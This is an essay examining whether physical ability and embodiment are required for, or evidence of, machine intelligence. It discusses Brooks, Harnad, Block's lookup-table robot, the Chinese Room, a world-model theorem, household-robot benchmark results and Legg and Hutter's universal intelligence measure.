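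Brooks also argued that programmers had been doing the hard part for their machines. Someone who describes a problem to a computer in symbols has already decided what matters and what to leave out, and Brooks thought this decision was the essence of intelligence. Deep Blue's operator typed in each move, so the computer never had to find the board in a room or distinguish a chess piece from a coffee cup. Brooks's laboratory instead built robots from simple layers, each linking sensors directly to motors. One robot, Herbert, collected empty drinks cans from offices at MIT without any central model of the building.

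The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad reached a similar conclusion from a problem about meaning. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more symbols they don't understand. Harnad argued in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) that some symbols have to connect to things in the world through the ability to pick those things out. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991) he therefore proposed a Total Turing Test, which requires a machine to match everything people can do with words and with objects, including recognising, sorting and handling objects. He suspected that a machine would need many of these abilities even to pass the ordinary typed test.

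Chess is a weak example for Harnad's argument, because the rules define a knight completely. Players who lose a knight can replace it with a bottle cap without affecting the game. A machine that has the rules therefore has everything it needs to play. The argument is more persuasive for words like "cup" and "slippery", which no set of rules defines so completely.

### A proof without a robot

Recent AI mathematics challenges both men's arguments more than Deep Blue did. One proof by GPT-5.4 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, concerns a subject in number theory that Paul Erdős opened up in 1935. Everyone who had worked on it since had translated the problem from analysis into probability, which seemed natural. The model, working without a robot body, stayed with analysis and found an efficient route that they had missed.

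Machines mastered advanced mathematics while they still had trouble with ordinary housework, which supports Brooks's view that reasoning is easier than sensing and moving. But he thought reasoning would be easy for a creature that could already sense and move, and the model found its proof without ever moving around in the world.

His supporters could answer that the model has an indirect connection to the world through people. People with bodies counted and measured things, developed mathematics and wrote the text from which language models learn. That is true, and perhaps no mathematics would exist if nothing had ever acted on the physical world. But human mathematicians also learn most of their subject from other people's writing, and nobody thinks less of their proofs for it. If an indirect connection is enough, then a particular machine doesn't need a body to be intelligent, and the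 requirement applies only to its history.

All the earlier work had passed over the model's route, so it would also be hard to believe them if they said that the model merely recombined what people had written. One commentator compared the route to a new line in a well-studied chess opening that people had overlooked out of taste and habit.

Harnad has a better reply, because his test was always about whether a machine has a mind. He can accept that the model solved a hard problem and still doubt that it understood what it wrote. The proof can't settle that doubt, since a proof can be valid even if its author didn't understand it. But the proof is enough to show intelligence in Minsky's sense, the ability to solve hard problems.

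If using electricity and showing people output count as physical influence, then every working computer meets the requirement, even a pocket calculator, and the requirement can't be used to identify intelligent machines. This is a problem for a last defense of the requirement, which is that the model did have physical influence because its hardware used electricity and it produced text for people to read.

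This doesn't make physical skill a lesser ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list grasping with five fingers among the things that require intelligence, along with seeing objects in a cluttered scene and understanding speech. They expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things and far worse at others. In their view, a program that proves theorems but can't pick up a bishop has no single overall level of intelligence, because any way of weighing the two abilities would be arbitrary. Equally plausible scoring systems could give it very different scores.

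A strange failure proves little by itself. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as evidence that they lack general intelligence. Excellent results on one kind of task are also weak evidence of ability at other kinds, and how weak depends on how closely the abilities are linked. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue from research on animals and people that abilities are often only weakly linked, and they expect the same of machines. If testers found that machines which improve at mathematics reliably improve at handling objects too, measuring intelligence on a single scale would lose less information than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suppose.

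## A robot that looks up every move in a table

A program without a robot body can prove a theorem, so intelligence doesn't require much physical influence. It is harder to say whether physical influence is enough to show intelligence. A thermostat is a weak counterexample because it can do only one thing. A stronger counterexample would be a machine that matches people at everything and still plainly lacks intelligence.

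In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation as well as a person. Its programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which the machine's side makes sense. To give it a consistent personality, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types the fourth. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

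Block argues that programmers could give a robot every human behavioural capacity in the same way. An eye that sends the brain pictures made of black and white dots can send only a finite number of pictures, and so a finite number of sequences in a given time. Nobody would call Martians unintelligent for having such eyes. Programmers could in principle list every sequence of sensations and write a movement beside each one.

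Suppose a household robot makes tea by looking up each movement in a table. At each step, its sensors give one of 1,000 possible readings, and the robot looks up the whole sequence of readings since it started. The table lists one movement for each sequence. If someone hides the kettle, the readings change, so the robot follows different entries and searches the cupboards.

### The premise that fails

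This robot satisfies the first premise of the argument for intelligence because it makes tea from different starting points, even when something interferes. It satisfies the second because tea is unlikely to come about on its own.

The third premise, that the system itself does the work, is open to dispute. Block holds that all the intelligence such a machine shows belongs to its programmers. If the robot catches a falling cup on its forearm, one of them thought of that exact catch. But Block thinks a designed machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as people do even though their parents produced them.

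A defender of the claim could therefore say that the robot fails premise 3. But Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. Then no programmers would deserve the credit, but the robot still wouldn't forecast anything or compare actions. The argument would fail at premise 4, which requires prediction, unless looking up an entry counts as predicting. If it does, premise 5 implies that a robot reading from a list is intelligent. The constitution reading doesn't need premise 4, so on that reading the accidental robot is a direct counterexample to premise 5.

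### More entries than atoms

With 1,000 possible readings at each step, there are 1,000 possible sequences after one step, a million after two and 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, after a hundred. The table needs an entry for every sequence. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could store an entry, a table covering a hundred steps would need the atoms of about 10²²⁰ such universes. At ten steps a second, a robot whose table used every atom in our universe would run out of entries at the 27th step, less than three seconds into making tea.

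A thousand readings is also very few for a robot. A camera with 100 pixels, each black or white, can produce about 10³⁰ different pictures, so by the third step its table would need more atoms than the universe has.

Block considers the same objection to the conversation machine. He starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 sentences could then go 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways. Block also describes a version that stores one reply to each series of remarks, but it would need about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies, which is still far too many to store.

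Engineers could build a table-driven robot that uses only its last three readings, since a table with a billion entries fits on a memory card. But that robot would have no record of where it detected the tea four steps ago. An inspector could expose the robot by giving it a task that depends on something that happened before its last three readings.

Knowing the size of a robot's memory also helps to rule out a table. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that a table grows with its number of entries even under the most efficient coding, so a program that calculates its answers eventually needs less space. Suppose a robot has a terabyte of memory, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Even at one bit per entry, it could store movements for fewer than one percent of the 10¹⁵ possible sequences of five readings. If an inspector tries ten of these sequences at random and the robot responds well to all of them,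 it is almost certainly not using a table.

The robot might still follow a simple rule that works for all ten, as a thermostat does. Ruling out a lookup table therefore doesn't show that a robot predicts anything. Real kitchens are also far less varied than random sequences of readings, so memorized movements may be enough in the rooms a robot's makers expected.

Relaying someone else's moves is a simpler way to imitate skill than looking up moves in a table. Block describes a man who played chess against two grandmasters at once, with White on one board and Black on the other. He copied each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so they were playing each other. An observer of either game would have seen him play excellent chess, though he chose none of the moves himself. Someone who judges a robot by its results also has to check for this kind of relay.

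### A practical test and a definition

Block's argument doesn't depend on whether anyone could build his machine. He is attacking a view about what intelligence is, and a definition has to give the right answer in imaginary cases too. He notes that people could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive, even if they had no better one.

A test can be useful for detecting something without defining it. Chemists, for example, use litmus paper to detect acids because few other things they meet turn it red. If somebody imagined a substance that turned litmus red without being an acid, the test would be just as useful, but the imagined case would be enough to show that "acid" doesn't mean "whatever turns litmus red".

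Physical results can remain a useful test of intelligence. If they are treated as evidence of intelligence, the table robot is only a weak objection, because nothing in this universe could match people across so many situations by looking up stored movements. If they are taken to constitute intelligence, the table's size is irrelevant. The objection then depends on whether the robot would be intelligent if it existed, and philosophers disagree about that.

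One way to save the definition is to exclude machines that would need impossible amounts of resources. The AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. On this basis, Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that an intelligent system must respond sensibly without such an explosion. Yudkowsky's efficiency requirement would exclude the table for much the same reason.

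Block replies that anyone who sets this condition concedes his main point, because they are judging a machine partly by how it works inside. He also thinks the condition is either too strict or too weak. If a system must avoid the explosion altogether, people may not meet the condition, since human brains may only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, a smaller table with some clever tricks might pass a test of ordinary length.

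Block's other example is a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body to make a robot behave exactly as that person would. The resources it needs don't have to grow exponentially. Block thinks it is arguably unintelligent but admits that his case for this is incomplete. It is a much less convincing counterexample than the table, because a simulation that detailed would reproduce every step of the person's reasoning.

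### The Chinese Room

In John Searle's thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He identifies the characters by their shapes, follows the rules for them and passes out other characters, which the people outside read as fluent answers. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands none of the conversation. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. The thought experiment doesn't depend on the program using a table.

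One reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, but still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant.

The robot reply holds that the Chinese room lacks understanding because it is isolated from the world. If the computer controlled a robot that could see, walk and hammer nails, its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. On this view, a robot that hands over a cup when someone asks for one in Chinese has a better claim to understanding the word than a program that only exchanges text.

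Searle answers first that anyone who adds a causal connection to the world has conceded that handling symbols isn't enough. He then argues that the connection doesn't help. He puts the man and the rulebook inside the robot. Some of the symbols that reach the man now come from the robot's camera, and some that he sends out move its arms, but nobody tells him this, so to him they are all just more shapes. He understands no more than before, even though the robot walks about and fetches cups.

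Harnad, who argued that symbols need a connection to things in the world, objected that cameras and motors do physical work that handling symbols can't replace. The man in Searle's argument therefore doesn't do everything the robot does, so his ignorance doesn't prove that the robot understands nothing. Harnad's objection doesn't prove that the robot understands, either.

Searle's argument doesn't affect what the robot can do, since the robot fetches the cup whether or not anything in it understands the request. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* uses "weak AI" for the view that machines can act intelligently and "strong AI" for the view that such actions can be real intelligence, which is the view Searle attacks. The encyclopedia also separates thought, which involves representing things, from sentience, which involves feeling. Philosophers disagree about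 whether either can exist without the other.

Watching a robot make tea in many kitchens shows directly what it can do. Concluding that it knows what tea is, or feels the heat of the kettle, requires a further argument. The definitions from McCarthy and from Legg and Hutter are about ability, so they don't require consciousness. Block uses "intelligence" to mean something like having thought or reason, so part of his dispute with these writers is about what the word means. Measured by ability alone, the table robot does very well for a hundred steps and then runs out of entries. Block would reply that people don't last forever either, and that a longer table could cover a lifetime.

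### Reading a model of the world from an agent's choices

Even when intelligence means only ability, premise 4 needs support. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) provide some in *General agents contain world models*, where they prove that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks must contain accurate information about the effects of its actions.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" covers many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean a set of estimated probabilities, one for each way an action might change the world. If the world is in state *s* and the agent takes action *a*, *P* is the probability that the next state will be *s′*.

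They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, and the probabilities of their outcomes never change. It always sees the current state and doesn't act at random. An experimenter can give it goals made of steps, such as "eventually be in the kitchen" or "have the door open next", and can offer a choice between sequences of steps. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth *n* if, for every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

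The experimenter can then estimate each *P* from the agent's choices alone, with an error no larger than this:

error ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a door that opens on 30 percent of pushes, *P* is 0.3, and the largest possible errors are as follows.

| Depth of goals | Agent at least 90% as successful as possible | Agent at least 10% as successful as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
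| 101 | 0.068 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.022 | 0.065 |

Even an agent that usually fails must contain a fairly accurate model if it meets this modest standard on very long goals. Rare events are an exception. If the door falls off its hinges once in a thousand pushes, the agent that is at least 90 percent as successful as possible could misjudge that probability by 0.0047 at a depth of 101, which is almost five times the true value.

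The experimenter extracts the model by offering the robot bets. Suppose the robot first presses a red or a blue button and then pushes the door 20 times. Red wins if the door opens at most *r* times, and blue wins if it opens more than *r* times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so the best it can do is bet on the more likely outcome. Blue has a 58 percent chance of winning when *r* is 5, and red has a 61 percent chance when *r* is 6.

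A perfect agent will therefore press blue for every value of *r* up to 5 and red from 6 onwards. The experimenter can infer from that switch that the door opens on between about 28 and 33 percent of pushes. Bets on other actions reveal the other probabilities. A less successful agent may press the wrong button when the two outcomes are almost equally likely and so switch too early or too late, which is why the possible error grows with δ.

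The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that looks only one step ahead. If its goal is to have the door open after its next action, it needs to know only whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work. It will push if pushing has a 30 percent chance of working and pulling 20 percent, and also if the chances are 90 and 10 percent. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices can't be used to put any useful limits on the probabilities. Longer goals are different because the agent has to judge how often something will happen over many attempts.

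They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### What the theorem adds

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks, who thought intelligent behaviour could emerge without an internal model of the world. The theorem allows for simple robots that have no such model, like Brooks's can-collecting Herbert. But if its assumptions hold, any robot that can succeed at a wide range of many-step goals must contain a model in some form, even if its designers did not intend it to.

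This only partly supports premise 4. The theorem shows that the agent contains the information needed to predict, but Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan. Because they assume nothing about how the agent works, the theorem applies even to a table. If Block's robot had entries for all the bets, an experimenter could work out from them how often the door opens, even though the robot never calculates anything.

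The theorem implies that a robot that succeeds at many long goals contains a model. The robot can't store a separate movement for every situation because the table would be too large, so it must produce its movements from something much more compact. It could do this by planning with the model, though nobody has proved that this is the only way.

Real robots also fall outside the theorem's assumptions because they see only part of their surroundings, their batteries run down and their doors wear out. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the environment and to agents that sometimes act at random, provided that δ is below one half. Without that limit, an agent could choose its button by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing.

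The extension covers even an agent that receives the same observation everywhere and so never knows where it is. Because the goals have no deadline, such an agent can wander at random until it has pushed the door 20 times. Its only intelligent decision is which button to press at the start. The bets therefore test whether an agent knows the odds, not how well it moves. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if the agent also had to finish quickly, as most useful robots do.

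Even a robot that reliably clears a dinner table every evening has therefore not met the theorem's conditions. The theorem also concerns new goals in an unchanging environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge, including facts about cause and effect that an agent could lack even if it knew all the probabilities.

### Pelczar and Guan on whether performance is enough

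The philosopher Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, defends the conclusion that Block thinks absurd. In his version of the table, surgeons replace a person's brain with a computer that runs a huge set of spreadsheets. Each row lists a possible sensory input, the signal to send to the muscles and the number of the sheet to open next. The body behaves exactly as before. On the type of view that Pelczar defends, the person with the spreadsheets has a mind just like the original's. Yudkowsky wrote in *GAZP vs. GLUT* that he couldn't recall anyone claiming that such a table is conscious.

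Pelczar argues that beliefs and desires are whatever directly causes the behaviour from which people infer them. In a brain, that cause is the way signals to the muscles depend on signals from the senses, and the wiring in between matters only because it produces that dependence. He adds that natural selection favoured brains mainly for the behaviour they produced. He argues separately that consciousness also follows from these inputs and outputs, though only through the laws of nature.

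Some critics say the spreadsheets can't adapt because somebody wrote them in advance. Pelczar replies that earlier inputs determine which sheet is open, so the system's responses change with experience. He also denies that inefficiency rules out a mind. Warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones to keep a viable temperature, but both regulate it.

The argument from natural selection is weaker than it looks. Selection could not have favoured brains over tables, because the table can't exist. Every animal that behaved cleverly did so through some compact kind of processing, so evolutionary history fits both the view that intelligence is the ability to produce behaviour and the view that it is the processing itself.

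Pelczar also doesn't claim that results in the outside world are enough. He imagines surgeons disconnecting a sane man's brain from his body and reconnecting it differently, so that the man behaves as if he were insane. The brain hasn't changed, and Pelczar thinks the man is still sane. On this account, behaviour is only evidence of what matters, which is how the brain's outputs depend on its inputs.

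In the philosophy thesis *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, Xin Guan argues that performing well for given ends does not make anything intelligent. A student can solve a mathematics problem by blindly following a procedure, and a homeowner can make a fortune from rising house prices without having foreseen them. Guan points out that a standard of good performance is also incomplete until somebody chooses the test environments, decides which aspects of the agent matter and sets a pass mark. Guan proposes instead that intelligence arises from a network of motivations that generate further motivations, together with the ability to adapt, and rejects the idea that developers can aim only for useful machines and expect intelligence to emerge as a by-product.

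The student and the homeowner are good counterexamples to judging intelligence by a single success, but they do little to weaken Pelczar's position. The student would fail at a slightly different problem, and the homeowner would do no better than anyone else in another market. Pelczar requires the right response to every input, which neither could give.

The table robot is a problem for Guan as well, because it could give all the right responses. If its programmers copied a real person, the table would include the moments when that person lost interest in tea and took up gardening. The robot would seem to form new motives and adapt to them. To deny that the motives were real, Guan would have to appeal to how the robot produced its behaviour, as Block does.

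## Trained robots in unfamiliar rooms

Many household robots now learn largely by copying people. No robot could store a movement for every situation, but one that has copied enough human movements may succeed by repeating them in the rooms where it trained. Researchers can find out how much of a robot's success comes from memorized movements by changing the room.

### From an instruction to a movement

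A robot policy is the trained program that turns a robot's sensor readings and instructions into movements. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence. Its developers started with a network already trained on text and images from the web, then trained it on recorded demonstrations, in which people typically control the robot remotely. For each moment of a recording, training makes the network more likely to produce the recorded movement when given the camera images, joint positions and instruction.

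About 400 hours of these recordings show wheeled, two-armed robots doing housework in about 100 homes. These 400 hours supplied only 2.4 percent of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other robots, captioned pictures, questions about images and similar sources.

Suppose someone tells the robot to put the dishes in the sink. Cameras on its body and wrists send images to the network, which first writes the next step in words, such as "pick up the plate". The network then refines a set of random numbers in ten passes into 50 commands, which cover one second of movement. Each command sets 18 or 19 quantities, such as the positions of the arms and the speed of the base. No other program plans a path or checks for collisions.

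If the plate slips, later images show it lying on the counter. The network generates new movements from those images, and since people in the demonstrations reached for plates on counters, the robot should reach for this one again without a special rule about slips. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.5* (2025), describes a policy that can cope when people interfere with its work. But Black and colleagues found that it could get distracted and open and close a drawer several times while putting things away, and that the robot's arm could block its view of a spill it was meant to wipe.

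π0.5 learns to predict what a demonstrator would do next. The fourth premise of the argument for intelligence requires something else, a prediction of what the system's own actions will lead to. A later policy comes closer. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, add a second network that draws pictures of how the scene should look a few moments later, and the policy moves the robot towards that picture. In the recordings, robots carried food only from the fridge to the microwave. When the researchers asked for the reverse, the pictures were critical to success. They are forecasts of a sort, though the system doesn't draw the results of several actions and choose between them.

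### Moving the salad dressing

Developers often test policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. By 2025 many policies succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only in very slight changes to where the objects start. A policy can therefore score well by repeating what it did in training.

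Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further, changed their appearance, reworded instructions, altered tasks and replaced backgrounds. They gave three policies 50 attempts at each task. Success rates that had been above 90 percent fell as low as zero. When the objects were moved, π0.5 still succeeded 38 percent of the time on one group of tasks, while its predecessor π0 and another policy, OpenVLA, never succeeded.

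How the robots failed is more informative than their scores. In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the gripper closed on the air where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of soup there, the robot picked up the soup. It also reached for the salad dressing when the instruction was "xxx". In another test, a policy could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, but failed when given a single instruction to do both.

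Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. On average, success fell by 62 percentage points when they moved the main camera, by 60 when the arm started in a different pose, and by 25 when they reworded the instruction. The table shows two of those ten policies beside a newer one, ABot-M0, which *RoboSeed* (2026) tested under the same kinds of change without extra training.

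| Success rate (%) | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 94.2 | 97.1 | 96.8 |
| Camera moved | 15.8 | 59.7 | 65.7 |
| Different starting pose | 6.6 | 37.2 | 60.8 |
| Instruction reworded | 61.0 | 81.5 | 83.9 |
| Different lighting | 79.6 | 85.8 | 94.9 |
| Different background | 78.5 | 92.4 | 94.1 |

A policy's success can drop after a change even if it hadn't memorized its movements. Moving a camera changes where everything appears in the image, and a person working through a periscope would also fumble at first. Two further tests by Fei and colleagues are more specific. Extra objects on the table made little difference to several policies, but moving the target object made a large one. When the researchers replaced all camera images with black frames, success fell almost to zero. The policies were therefore using their cameras, but apparently more to recognize a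 familiar scene than to locate the object.

The policies' resistance to rewording is also weak evidence that they follow instructions, because a robot that ignored its instructions would be unaffected by rewording too. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with a real one. When the researchers asked for tomato sauce instead of the usual alphabet soup, policies almost always failed and tended to keep reaching for the soup. Testers therefore need to include changes that should alter what the robot does as well as changes that shouldn't.

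Results from 2026 suggest that much of this weakness came from how developers trained the earlier policies, not from a fixed limit of learning by imitation. ABot-M0 succeeded in 80 percent of 10,030 altered versions of the tasks. A policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 87.8 percent overall. Its success rate was 96.2 percent with a different starting pose, but only 60.9 percent with a moved camera and 58.4 percent with a changed layout. In the same comparison, π0.5 scored 85.7 percent, far above its 38 percent in the test by Zhou and colleagues. The two tests differ in what they change and by how much, so neither score is a general measure of π0.5's robustness.

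*LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer benchmark, compares each policy with its own score in the unaltered setting, which is fairer to policies that were mediocre to begin with. When the camera moved, π0 kept 17 percent of its normal performance and ABot-M0 kept 68 percent.

These benchmarks mostly vary tasks that the policies were trained on. RoboCasa365, a larger set of simulated household tasks, also includes combinations of tasks that are absent from training. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports an average success rate of 57.4 percent on the whole set, 10.8 points above the previous best, with the largest gain on the unseen combinations.

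### Homes absent from training

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes where it had never trained. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and clothing in a laundry basket. They made ten attempts at each task in each home, and many tasks took two to five minutes. A person gave one general command, such as "place the dishes in the sink", and π0.5 chose the steps. Black and colleagues report that it succeeded consistently on a variety of tasks in every home.

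The scores are percentages of possible points, not success rates. With four dishes, the robot gets one point for picking up each dish and one for placing it in the sink. A robot that picked up all four but dropped them on the counter would score 50 percent. The researchers excluded attempts they had cancelled, for example because a robot broke down.

To test whether π0.5 followed instructions, Physical Intelligence placed five objects in an unfamiliar kitchen and asked the robot for one of them. A robot that couldn't interpret the request would pick the right object at most about 20 percent of the time. Physical Intelligence reported that π0.5 put the right object in the right place 83 percent of the time with familiar kinds of object and 94 percent with unfamiliar kinds, such as a funnel and safety goggles. The two tests used different tasks, so the higher score doesn't mean unfamiliar objects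 are easier. A version trained without web data scored 74 percent with the unfamiliar kinds, so some of the robot's ability to recognize them seems to have come from pictures on the web.

The best evidence that the robots don't rely on memorized rooms comes from an experiment in mock homes. Black and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on recordings from 3 to 104 locations, excluding the test homes, and performance generally improved with the number of locations. Another version, trained on recordings that included the test homes, did about as well as the one trained on 104 other locations.

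In another test, a human expert chose each next step for the robot, and it did slightly worse than when π0.5 chose. This supports the third premise, that the system itself does the work, at least for choosing the order of steps in a familiar chore.

In 2026 Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in 14 scenarios, set in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training. Each scenario consisted of three to six instructions, such as tidying items or cleaning up a spill. As of that October, π0.7 was still the newest numbered model on Physical Intelligence's list of releases. Ai and colleagues report a high success rate, well above that of π0.5. But a person had already divided each job into steps, which gave the robot more help than the single command in the earlier trial.

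Ai and colleagues also moved a familiar chore to a different robot. They had recorded people folding laundry with small, light robot arms, and doing other tasks, but never folding laundry, with a pair of larger industrial arms. Controlling the larger arms, π0.7 succeeded at folding shirts 80 percent of the time. Ten expert operators, with an average of 375 hours' experience controlling robots, tried the same job on the larger arms for the first time and succeeded 80.6 percent of the time. The policy gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the larger arms, whereas the demonstrators had often tilted the gripper, so it was not only replaying recorded movements.

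π0.7 still needed a person's help with long new tasks. It failed when simply asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, but it could load the air fryer when someone talked it through each step. The researchers then used records of such coaching to train a program to give the instructions. With that program, the robot did nearly as well as with a live coach.

Physical Intelligence ran all these tests on its own models, but other groups have also tested π0.5. *APT* (2026) describes 110 trials with real robots, which started with familiar objects and then introduced unfamiliar objects, containers and surroundings. π0.5 did well with familiar objects but much worse as more things changed. The paper also presents a rival policy that did better throughout, so these testers had an interest in the outcome too.

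*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) offers a cheap set of real-robot tests that any laboratory can reproduce. In one set of results, a policy folded a towel in five out of five attempts under familiar conditions and four out of five under unfamiliar ones, but its success at stacking blocks fell from two in five to none. With so few attempts, a policy with a true success rate of one in three would still succeed at least four times out of five in about one of every 22 such tests.

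Outside the laboratory, Physical Intelligence describes a partner's laundry-folding robots in homes and laundromats, which still have remote staff who step in when needed.

### A formula for success everywhere

These trials cover a few rooms and a few chores. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that covers every environment a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π stands for the agent and is unrelated to the names of the robot policies. μ stands for an environment, which includes a goal because it gives the agent rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over all environments, and Υ is the agent's universal intelligence.

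The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of each environment μ, and it halves with every extra bit in the environment's shortest description. The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many environments and the total must be finite. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents that prefer the simplest explanation of what they observe. The weight doesn't depend on difficulty, so a very complicated environment that always gives the full reward has a low weight even though it is easy.

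A toy example with three environments shows how the sum works. The lengths in bits are invented and far shorter than real ones. The two agents are a robot that clears tables perfectly but does nothing else, and a simple program that learns which buttons give rewards.

| Environment | K | Weight | Table-clearing robot | Button learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left button always pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
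| Switching buttons each time pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Clearing a table pays | 5 | 1/32 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.031 | 0.325 |

The button learner scores ten times as much as the robot. Legg and Hutter accept results like this. They rank a very basic learning program above Deep Blue, because Deep Blue fails to exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

The result is harder to accept as a measure of physical ability. A program that described a real kitchen, with its crockery, friction and light, would be enormously long. Even if it were only 100 bits long, its weight would be less than one in a million trillion trillion. Success in kitchens would therefore add almost nothing to the total, and an agent could come close to the highest possible score without being able to clear a table. The formula measures breadth across all possible environments and gives no special weight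 to physical ones.

The ranking can also depend on the programming language. Suppose a language has a built-in command for the table, so that the three lengths become 4, 5 and 1 bits. The robot then scores 0.5 and the button learner 0.081. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the language can change how agents rank, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the languages are simple.

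Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method can find K. Proving that a program is the shortest one that gives a certain output requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those never stop running, and no general method can identify all the programs that never stop. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating Υ by generating environments at random, testing the agent in each and adding up the weighted scores.

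A set of robot tasks stands in for the sum in a similar way. Testers choose a limited number of rooms and chores, measure success in each and combine the results. The weights of the tasks don't depend on simplicity and may be almost accidental. In the test of ABot-M0, moved cameras and different starting poses made up 31 percent of the altered tasks. If they had made up half, with the same success rates for each kind of change, ABot-M0's overall score would have been 75.5 percent instead of 80.

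The bigger difference is that people choose and publish the robot tasks. Legg and Hutter compare a definition of intelligence with a definition of randomness. If "random" meant passing a fixed list of tests, someone could design a completely regular sequence that passed them all. LIBERO had much the same problem because policies could train on the same tasks they would later be tested on.

### Breadth, depth, plasticity and continuity

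A single total also hides the different ways robots fail. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from Shanghai AI Laboratory, separates four dimensions of competence. Breadth is the range of physical conditions in which a robot acts effectively. Depth is how well it performs within that range, including its accuracy, reliability and ability to recover from mistakes. Plasticity is its ability to learn when its existing skills aren't enough. Continuity is how much of what it learns it keeps and builds on.

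According to the survey, breadth should not be measured by counting tasks, because picking up a cup and a mug may need the same grasp, while picking up a wet cup may need a different one. A factory arm that makes one weld perfectly has depth but little breadth. A robot that learned a new chore in ten minutes and lost it overnight would have plasticity without continuity.

Plasticity depends on the demands of learning as well as the result. Two robots may both learn to fold nine shirts in ten, one after 20 attempts and the other after 20,000. The survey counts time, computation, risk and human supervision among those demands. This resembles Yudkowsky's requirement of efficiency, but it applies to learning a skill rather than using one.

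*Physical AI* also distinguishes three ways a robot may succeed at something unfamiliar. In direct transfer, it uses skills it already has. In episodic adaptation, it gets past the current difficulty but doesn't keep what helped. In persistent capability expansion, it keeps what helped and can then do things it couldn't do before, without losing its older skills or its ability to learn.

π0.5's work in new homes was direct transfer. So was the shirt folding, since π0.7 had no chance to practise folding with the larger arms. Loading a sweet potato with a coach was at most episodic adaptation, because the robot would have needed the coach again the next time. Training a program on the coaching records made the change last. To count it as persistent expansion, researchers would also have to show that the robot's older skills had survived. They would have to include their own work in the cost,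 since it was they who decided what to record and when to retrain.

### One room, many rooms and new tasks

A robot that clears a table 95 times out of 100 in the room where it trained will probably keep doing so while the room stays the same. That may be enough in a factory. But the score doesn't show that the robot can find a plate, because its policy may reach for the usual place whether or not a plate is there. The score also gives little support to the first premise of the argument for intelligence, which requires varied starting points and disturbances.

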